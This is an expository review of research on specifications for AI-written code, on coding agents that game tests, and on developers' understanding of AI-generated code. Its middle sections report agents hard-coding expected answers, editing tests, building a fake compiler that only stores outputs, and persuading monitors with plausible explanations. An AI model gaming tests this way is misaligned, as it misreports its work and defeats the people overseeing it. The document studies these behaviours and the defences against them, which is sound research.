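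The statements can be more or less formal. For example, a request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. A single test can show which result is intended. A code contract states a condition that the program checks every time it runs, such as that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. A logical contract states the condition for all possible inputs, and a verifier proves it in advance. The most formal specifications are written in small special-purpose languages and are complete enough to generate the code. Researchers have used one such language to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats. A team can use tests for most of its software and reserve full logical specifications for the parts where a mistake would do serious damage.

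Lahiri argues for checking specifications mechanically, partly because experts easily miss flaws in them. Reviewers had labelled one AI-written specification "strong" for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the altered outputs still satisfied the specification. The check needs correct outputs to start from, which someone still has to supply.

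An early system called TiCoder clarifies what the user wants by asking about specific cases. It has a model write several candidate programs, finds an input for which they produce different results, and shows the user one of those results. If the task is to find the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, published in 2024, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort. The effect was large, though the sample was small, the tasks were short benchmark problems and the models are now old. The result makes sense because a question about one concrete case is much easier to answer than a question about a whole program.

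In the newest work, users answer questions about more than tests. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, began by sorting about 400 bugs in code from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% would have been visible to someone reading an exact plain-English description of what the code did. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model guessed, for example by silently returning a default value where the user wanted an error.

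Their system translates the finished code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules to keep the translation from hiding mistakes. An AI then compares this text with the original request and asks the user about lines that look doubtful. The system uses the answers to repair the code, and an automatic checker tests the result against properties the user has approved. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark.

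Those figures come from simulations in which a language model played the user and could always look up the answer in the correct program. A real owner may not have decided what she wants. Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, half of them with little programming experience, and the system's pass rate was between the two simulated results. This is only weak confirmation, because the study had eight tasks and two people per task for each method. Answering the system's questions could also be a burden. On difficult finance tasks with GPT-5.4, it asked 86 questions per task, and a little under half of them led to no change in the code.

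### How well people read formal statements

The owner can read and approve the draft contract itself instead of answering questions about cases. The evidence on how well this works is discouraging, although it mostly concerns logics that describe behaviour over time rather than ordinary preconditions and postconditions.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal specification for the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Rewriting the formula in indented English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the English, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty.

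Participants' tendency to approve matters more than their average accuracy. They approved valid specifications more often than not, but they did the same with specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner who reads a contract and imagines the service working properly would make the same mistake. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and no less so when wrong.

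Participants were doing an unfamiliar task for small payments, and most had no training. Experts in a system they know would surely do better, but studies of trained people have also found many errors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating what must always or eventually happen. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants misread operators such as "until" and "finally", and sometimes ignored an operator or added one that wasn't there. They generally did well when translating formulas into English and worse in the other direction. In an earlier study of Z, a specification language, students on a verification course identified symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Lahiri also reports that automated checks found three specifications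 that people had mislabelled. It therefore seems unwise to treat a person's approval of a formula as strong evidence that the formula is right.

Siu and colleagues propose exploring several remedies. Designers could show people several specifications and ask which is valid, show examples of what a specification allows, or rewrite the specification in an equivalent form that is easier to use. People could also train in finding broken rules, as auditors do. TiCoder's tests already give users concrete examples to judge.

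### Does approving a draft still set the direction?

Suppose an agent drafts a contract for refunds with a clause that forbids any refund larger than the original charge. The payments owner reads the clause, sees that it matches her acceptance test, and approves it. But the clause permits two $60 refunds on a $100 charge. If the agent had shown her that case, she would have rejected the clause at once.

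She formally approves the contract in both versions of the story, but she directs the outcome only in the second. In the first, she is Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who has formal authority but agrees to what the agent proposes. Judging a case where two readings of her request give different results puts her own preference into the contract, whereas approving a formula she can't fully interpret leaves the agent's reading in place. She doesn't need to write the contract or understand logic to judge a case. But she depends on whoever chooses the cases, and a drafting agent that misunderstood her may not notice that there is anything to ask. Using a different model to look for cases should help, though different models can share a misunderstanding. The cases matter even more if the agent that writes the code will exploit any loose clause.

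The owner could have resolved the ambiguity about double refunds on the first day, because she already knew the answer. Much of what Yuan and colleagues found in their bug study is like this, and the experiments give good reason for optimism about such gaps. An AI drafter may even produce a better specification than she would have written alone. She forgot to ask for records of failed charges, but a model trained on examples of many payment systems might well prompt her to decide whether she wants them.

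Other requirements don't exist yet when she signs off. Suppose that after launch, customers whose payment seems to hang try again with a second card, and both charges eventually go through. Each request has its own identifier, so the service has met its contract, but customers have paid twice. Questions about the draft would not reliably have revealed this problem, because it depends on how customers behave at the real checkout page. An experienced payments engineer might have predicted it, so the line between overlooked requirements and new ones is blurred, but some needs will always appear only in use.

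The experiments can't measure how well anyone handles those, because in every benchmark described here somebody had fixed the right answer in advance, as tests or a reference solution. The closest case arose by accident in Yuan and colleagues' evaluation, where one task asked for a program that deletes certain files and records their names in a log. The tests also required a particular logging function that the request never mentioned, and their system had little chance of asking about it. Lahiri's list of open problems includes live systems, with their stored data and simultaneous requests, and changes to existing software.

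For needs of this second kind, the owner has to keep directing the service after she approves the specification, by learning what happens in use and amending the contract. An agent that redrafts the contract to add one rule may weaken another. Two practices from these studies would help. Wang and colleagues' system locks each part of a specification once it passes its checks, so that later repairs can't loosen it. TiCoder keeps approved tests as permanent checks. If the owner keeps every case she has ruled on, including the double refund, she can run them all against each new draft without reading the logic.

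## Experiments on coding agents that work to a fixed specification

After the payments owner turns her rulings into tests, the agent works until the tests pass, possibly in a way she would not accept. Specification gaming means satisfying a specification or test as written without fulfilling its intent. Many researchers call it reward hacking, because in training the score is the agent's reward.

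The problem is much older than coding agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna et al., 2020) collects cases that go back decades, and two classic examples come from programs that evolved by trial and error. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a 1998 case in which an algorithm for landing aircraft in a simulator got a perfect score by producing a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that GenProg, an early system for repairing code, returned an empty list for a sorting task because the checker, like the weak sorting contract described earlier, required only that the output be in order.

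Those programs had only a score to guide them. A coding agent also gets a prose description, so researchers can check whether it follows the description or only the tests.

### Passing the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest programs in these experiments. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check a single feature. It can run these tests and revise its code many times. The researchers then run held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which combine the same features in the way a real user would. The specification requires these combinations to work, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

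The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible score − held-out score

In one task, an agent builds a SQL database. The visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test might combine all three in one query. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so Δ was 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share information, so grouping failed on any column that came from a join. Like the retry rules that multiplied to 27 calls, this fault can't be found by checking each part on its own. The 65-point figure is somewhat imprecise because the task has only 11 held-out tests, and each one moves Δ by about nine points.

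Zhao and colleagues ran the tasks about 2,000 times, using Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenCode with several models. Nearly every combination came close to a full score on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely, and the gap between the two was larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the paper's abstract says 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size is still a weak guide to any particular run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

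### Gaming or lack of skill?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive Δ as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests, because the held-out tests add no new requirements and an agent that had met the specification would pass them too. But an agent that tried honestly to build a database and wasn't capable enough would also produce a positive Δ.

Much of Zhao and colleagues' own evidence points to lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests. When the researchers sorted the finished programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and many more unhandled edge cases and features that did not work together. They also say that the database failure was not deliberate. In another experiment, they added tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the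 agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard.

Δ can also be positive without any gaming of the visible tests. In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 had built a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, although nobody had developed it against either. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly. The payments owner could easily make the same omission by testing only the requests that a correctly working checkout page would send.

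Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, one of three methods they tested for choosing which version of a program to develop further. They have an interest in the comparison, but the results are unfavorable to AIDE. In one run on the C compiler task, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version in the same run compiled nothing and only stored the expected results for the visible test programs, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the second version because it compares versions by their scores on the visible tests.

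Jain's plan for replacing code review includes having several agents attempt a task and keeping the best result. If "best" means the highest score on tests the agents can see, the plan has the same weakness as AIDE, and more attempts mean more chances of selecting code that passes those tests without doing the task.

A full set of passing tests misleads the owner whether the agent gamed the tests or lacked skill. The cause matters more when she chooses a remedy, because a more capable model should narrow a gap that comes from lack of skill but may be no less likely to game the tests.

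### When the tests contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that no program could both follow the written description and pass. They either changed one expected value or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description. The correct score on these tasks is therefore zero, and lack of skill cannot explain a pass.

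On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed value. It passed 54% of the versions with contradictory tests, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of 103 single-function contest problems with one changed value, so the pass rate depends heavily on the setting. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, the reverse of the pattern in SpecBench, though newer Claude models gamed them less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

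When given contradictory tests, these models altered the tests or deliberately wrote code that behaves inconsistently about half the time. An agent can't pass such tests any other way, so trust in the tests doesn't justify what the models did. An agent that meets just one odd expected value might reasonably believe the test, since tests are arguably often more up to date than descriptions. In one run, Opus 4.1 justified its change as keeping compatibility with older software.

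Gabor and colleagues looked for gaming on solvable tasks, which make up most of what people give to agents. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems, along with the tests and the script that ran them, and the agents could edit all of these files. On the 145 problems with clear descriptions and correct tests, outright gaming was rare. Codex with GPT-5 wrote expected answers into its code on one problem, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI edited the test script once, though its solution was correct anyway. Sonnet 4 also submitted partial solutions on 20.7% of the problems, using shortcuts that worked for many of the tests but did not solve the problem in general.

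The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or that accepted only one of several valid answers. On these, the three agents hard-coded the expected answers four, three and two times respectively. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the result fits with ImpossibleBench. Agents game tests much more often when no honest solution can pass them, so an owner may cause gaming by writing a faulty test.

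Evidence on newer models is thin and mixed. In a May 2026 version of EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues added models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant overall trend in gaming over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that gaming may have moved to harder tasks than theirs. By contrast, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on 81% of SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. The paper does not explain how this was measured, so the figure is not good evidence of a rise from GPT-5's 76%, but it does suggest that the problem persisted into the second half of 2026.

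### What gaming looks like in practice

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts these behaviours into seven kinds of shortcut. An automated review checked for them in the steps that one of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo, took while training on real bug-fixing tasks. One attempt could include several kinds. The table shows how often each occurred and how often the attempts that included it passed the tests.

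| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a change by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the set-up that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
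| Altering the tests or their expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Some of these behaviours are innocent, since a careful programmer would also read a project's history to find out why a line of code is there. The Qwen team describes the behaviours as opportunities for gaming. Only two of them were associated with above-average success, and both involve finding somebody else's answer. Those two can badly inflate a benchmark score, but they matter little to the payments owner because nobody has published a finished version of her service.

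She should worry more about code fitted to visible tests and about altered tests. The fake C compiler is an extreme example of code fitted to visible tests, and altering tests was the main form of gaming by Claude models in ImpossibleBench. In the Qwen team's data, both kinds of attempt passed less often than average. This may be because agents turn to them when stuck, or because the team had already closed some of the easier loopholes. SpecBench's most common failure, features that work alone but not together, does not fit any row of the table, which is another reason to see it mainly as a lack of skill.

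### Tests that reject correct work

A fixed set of tests can also reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in that version of SWE-bench. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description. One test, for example, imports a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

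OpenAI picked these 138 problems because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which alone make up 16% of the full 500. The problems had also passed an earlier screening, in which three experts reviewed each one to remove this kind of fault.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

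The tests in these benchmarks came from open-source projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change. The payments owner writes her tests as a specification, so they should be better. Still, the audits show how easily a test can require more or less than its author meant, or something different. The Qwen team found a task described only as "Code to delete a dataset", whose test required an exact output message, including a spelling mistake. An agent can pass such a test only by guessing, finding the original code, or fitting its answer to the test.

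Passing tests is also weak evidence that a change is good enough to keep. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a bug fix that merely hides the symptom can pass the same tests as one that removes the cause. A project's maintainer (the person who looks after its code) could object to such a fix, or to a change that works but damages the design, as Naur worried newcomers to a program would do. An owner who never reads the code cannot make that judgement herself.

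### Telling the agent what to do about a bad test

The simplest remedy is a clearer instruction. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Between the loosest and the strictest, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%, with no significant loss of performance on the unaltered problems. A stricter prompt had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

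Letting agents end the task by asking a human for help was more effective on those larger tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for the payments owner because she also learns from each request that something in her specification needs attention, but the option only works if she is willing to answer.

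Asking an agent to look for gaming in its own work is less dependable. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues' team had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the piece ran faster in isolation but the full program that used it did not. Having the agents review their own progress for gaming reduced the gaming rate from 78.5% to about 60% with some settings and did not lower it with others. On a different set of problems, one setting raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

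### Hiding and locking the tests

An owner can also stop agents from editing or seeing the tests. In ImpossibleBench, read-only tests kept performance high on ordinary tasks and worked well against models that cheated mainly by changing tests, such as Opus 4.1. They did not prevent other methods of cheating, such as treating a tested input as a special case. Such restrictions are ordinary access control, and owners have little reason to go without them.

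Hiding the tests altogether brought gaming close to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. This is probably partly because tests often contain requirements that the description omits, as OpenAI found in its audits, and an agent that can't see the tests has to guess at them. An owner who hides her tests therefore has to write a fuller description.

The payments owner can compromise by showing the agent some tests and holding others back, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. How much this reveals depends on what the held-out tests check. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gained little from it. On the clear problems, four honest solutions failed a held-out test because they were too slow or missed an edge case, while three of Sonnet 4's partial solutions passed every test. The held-out tests were similar to the visible ones, so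 code that passed the visible tests often passed these too. SpecBench's held-out tests combined features in ways the visible tests did not, and they exposed gaps of up to 100 points. The payments owner would therefore learn more from one held-out test that makes a charge, refunds part of it and then repeats the original request than from ten more tests of simple refunds.

Held-out tests become less useful with repeated use. If the overseer passes each failure back to the agent and asks for a fix, the agent soon starts writing code to fit those tests as well.

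### Using AI to watch for gaming

Gabor and colleagues had more success with AI judges that read the finished code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known case of gaming and raised one false alarm, although there were only 12 true cases to find across all the problems. Contest solutions are short, however. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of agents at work, and these monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on contest problems but 42–65% on SWE-bench. Some agents explained their changes plausibly enough to convince the monitor. The payments service is much more like the SWE-bench projects than the contest problems.

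A company that trains models can also penalise gaming during training. The Qwen team added a monitor to Qwen-Turbo's training that checked each attempt for known shortcuts, and the team updated the list as new ones appeared. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a known shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests using a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
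| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

This is one of the largest improvements measured, and the rise in honest passes suggests that the model learned to solve more problems properly. But the same kind of monitor was used for both the training penalty and the final count, so a shortcut it couldn't detect would be counted as an honest pass. The payments owner can't add such a monitor to a model she only rents, but she can reasonably ask the model's developer whether it used one.

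### Checking that the task is possible

Since contradictory tasks provoke so much gaming, it makes sense to look for contradictions before the coding agent starts. Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard does this with three AI agents. The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal model of the intended behaviour in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. The third matches each test to the part of the model it concerns. Lean then checks whether the model fails any of the tests. If the model fails one, the result is a proof of the conflict that anyone can recheck.

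Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on the same kind of altered SWE-bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues used. They compared it with an AI judge that could inspect the code and run the tests, and that decided by majority vote over five verdicts. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
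| Could not decide | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The two found about the same number of conflicts, but SpecGuard was much better at identifying the tasks it could not decide. An owner who also held back every undecided task would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but would hold back roughly a quarter of the sound tasks too. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task on average, so the main expense would be the owner's time on those tasks. Claude Fable 5 did better than Sol, finding 72.8% of the conflicts.

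SpecGuard's results were more modest on 22 real conflicts that people had reported on GitHub during 2026. It found nine, eight of them with a proof, wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

A proof here covers only the formal versions of the description and the test, as with any verified software. An experienced annotator checked 60 of the successful proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task. In one of the other eight, the conflict was real, but the proof never used the value the test required, so it would have succeeded whatever that value was.

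SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right and looks only for contradictions. No search for contradictions would find the gap in the owner's tests, which are consistent with her wish to prevent double charges but don't cover two requests that arrive together.

### Reviewing code against a stated rule

The last remedy is to have an AI reviewer compare the code with an explicit specification. In a small experiment in March, Zietsman (2026) tested a reviewer that had no specification. Each of five functions contained one planted bug that broke a convention in its field, such as how to apply tax bands or calculate part of an insurance premium. Claude reviewed each function five times without being told the convention. It found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of the five reviews. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known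 points. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Executable scenarios, short worked examples that run as tests, caught all five bugs.

The perfect score for the scenarios is weak evidence, because their author wrote them to target bugs already known to exist. The reviewer's failures are more informative, and using models from other companies did not eliminate them. In a follow-up with five new functions and four AI reviewers, no reviewer ever noticed a breach of a rule for coding hospital diagnoses. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude approved it in all five runs and stated the swapped figures as the official rule, while Gemini caught the mistake every time.

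The experiment offers only accidental evidence that a specification helps a reviewer. In a first run, comments in the code happened to state the correct conventions. Zietsman realised that the reviewer was using these comments as a specification to check the code against, so Zietsman removed them and started again. Zietsman did not deliberately compare the same reviewer with and without a written rule, though that study would be useful and easy to run. Zietsman also cites research in which models given requirements in prose often rejected code that met them, so a written rule may also cause false alarms.

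All the conventions in these experiments are published somewhere, so a model could in principle have learned them in training. The payments owner's shop will have unpublished rules, such as which refunds need a manager's approval. Reviewers can't check the code against those rules until the payments owner writes them down.

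## Controlled experiments on how well developers understand AI-written code

Tests, monitors and AI reviewers miss some faults, which a person then has to find. Suppose customers tell the payments owner that some refunds are arriving twice. To find the cause, she needs to understand the service, including which code handles refunds, what it stores, and what it does when a connection drops. Naur thought programmers gain this understanding by building the program, and Bainbridge feared that people lose it when they only supervise. Several experiments have tested whether people who have an AI write their code understand it less well. In most, they did, though the loss was often modest and varied a lot with how people used the AI.

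### Finding planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) is the most relevant experiment for an overseer because it measured understanding by asking people to find faults. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each got three small Java problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote a method for one problem by hand, used a chat model to produce a method for another, and only read the description of the third. Both methods had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants did not know that questions about understanding would follow.

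The researchers then planted errors, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. They put four in each of the participant's own methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. Participants searched all three pieces of code for the errors, with only the problem description to help them.

| | Written by hand | Produced with the chat model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
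| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were therefore 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more errors in it. Those figures are plain averages, whereas the significance test used only the time per error, adjusted for the task, its order and the participant's skill. By that measure, people were 22% quicker in handwritten code than in chat-model code (p = 0.043, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The advantage of chat-model code over unseen code was much larger and more certain, at 52% (p < 0.001). People evidently learn something about the code by prompting a model and fitting its output into place.

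Part of the advantage of handwritten code was that participants remembered writing it. They said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code, compared with 34% in chat-model code. Such memories fade, so the gap might be different a few months later.

On these small tasks, the chat model cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed 20% of the errors, compared with 11.5% without the model, and they did not use the time they saved to check more carefully. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two methods, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

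In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues also found that participants took longer to find errors if more of their final code came from the model or if they had copied more of the problem description into their prompts, and longer still if both were true. Copying the description is the closest thing here to giving an agent a specification. But somebody else had written that description, whereas an owner who writes her own specification has to think the problem through first.

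The model, Qwen3-32B, was modest and ran with its reasoning mode off. It failed the grading problem on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants had to engage with its mistakes. They would have less reason to do so with a stronger model, but its code might be closer to what a developer expects and so easier to follow.

The payments owner is closest to the third column of the table. She knows what the code should do, but she neither wrote it nor worked with the model's output. People in that position missed a third of the errors and took about twice as long over each one they found. Developers on ordinary teams are often in the same position, because they read code their colleagues wrote. But an ordinary team usually has someone in the first column for each piece of code, which the payments owner lacks.

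### Questions about people's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents instead of a chat model. They had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code (p < 0.002), usually considered a large effect.

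Some of those questions matter little for oversight. Half tested recall, such as which functions the code contained or which of two equivalent snippets it used. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how the website would behave if that piece changed. The agent group was clearly weaker on every type except questions about the effect of a change, which are probably the closest to what the payments owner needs to know.

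Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted changes by sending another prompt averaged 62%. However, the file-by-file group also had stronger backgrounds, and even its average was below the chatbot group's.

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports a larger trial that found a smaller loss of understanding. In it, 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, worked on one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code, which participants could look at while they answered. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. AI also raised the median completeness of the work from 35 to 84 points out of 100, so the questions about AI-assisted work often covered a more complete program, which may explain some of the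 difference in scores.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found the same trade-off among students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without it, but immediately afterwards they recalled less (41% compared with 53%).

### New libraries and unfamiliar code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new tool while an AI helps them use it. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a GPT-4o-based assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

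The gap was widest on debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into more errors while they worked and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug. If so, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes practice an overseer would later need. But the quiz covered the library in general, not the code each person had produced.

Two smaller studies used existing codebases and found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a 3,818-line web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they completed the first subtask in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores on questions about the codebase barely changed, from 52% to 48% (p = 0.59). However, they already knew the application when they used Copilot, which should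 have raised their scores with it.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with 247 files, which meant changing at least five of them. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and ten could only search the web. Afterwards everyone sketched the architecture and answered questions about implementation details. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without.

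AI also didn't help understanding in these two studies or in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), in which people read code with or without an AI assistant. They scored 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, although slower reaction times suggested the assistant increased their mental workload.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the main experiments by what they tested.

| Experiment | People | What the questions covered | With AI | Comparison group |
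|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Errors in one's own method | 80% | 88.5% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | One's own code | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | One's own website | lower by over 0.8 standard deviations | |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A new library | 50% | 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An existing codebase | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | An existing codebase | 59% | 62% |

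The clear losses in understanding were on questions about things participants would otherwise have written or worked out themselves. In an existing codebase, other people wrote most of the code, so both groups have to learn it by reading, and the group using AI misses less learning.

Sample size is the other likely reason. With groups of ten and eleven people and such widely spread scores, Alakmeh and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.3 on their scale. They would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, so their result is weak evidence that AI does no harm.

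Scores often varied more with how people used the AI than with whether they had it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who had the assistant write or debug everything averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the higher-scoring half went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had just written or inserted.

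These comparisons don't prove that better habits produce better understanding, because participants chose their own habits and stronger programmers may choose differently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's groups, some of which had only two or three members. It also cites a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mostly to people who used the assistant to explain concepts.

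*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a comparison of tools that provides better evidence. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code an AI has just generated, and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. The loss of understanding therefore seems to depend at least partly on the tool's design. The payments owner could ask for such explanations without writing any code, though she would still have to read them.

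### Changing the code later

Balepur and colleagues also tested maintenance more directly than a quiz can. They gave their students 20 more minutes to extend their own websites with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time, all the students had only the limited chatbot.

The former agent users did slightly better at this despite understanding their code less well, but they started from more complete websites. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The agent left students with better code but made them less able to build on it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a larger system, either effect could dominate, because better agents would leave better code but there would also be much more of it to understand.

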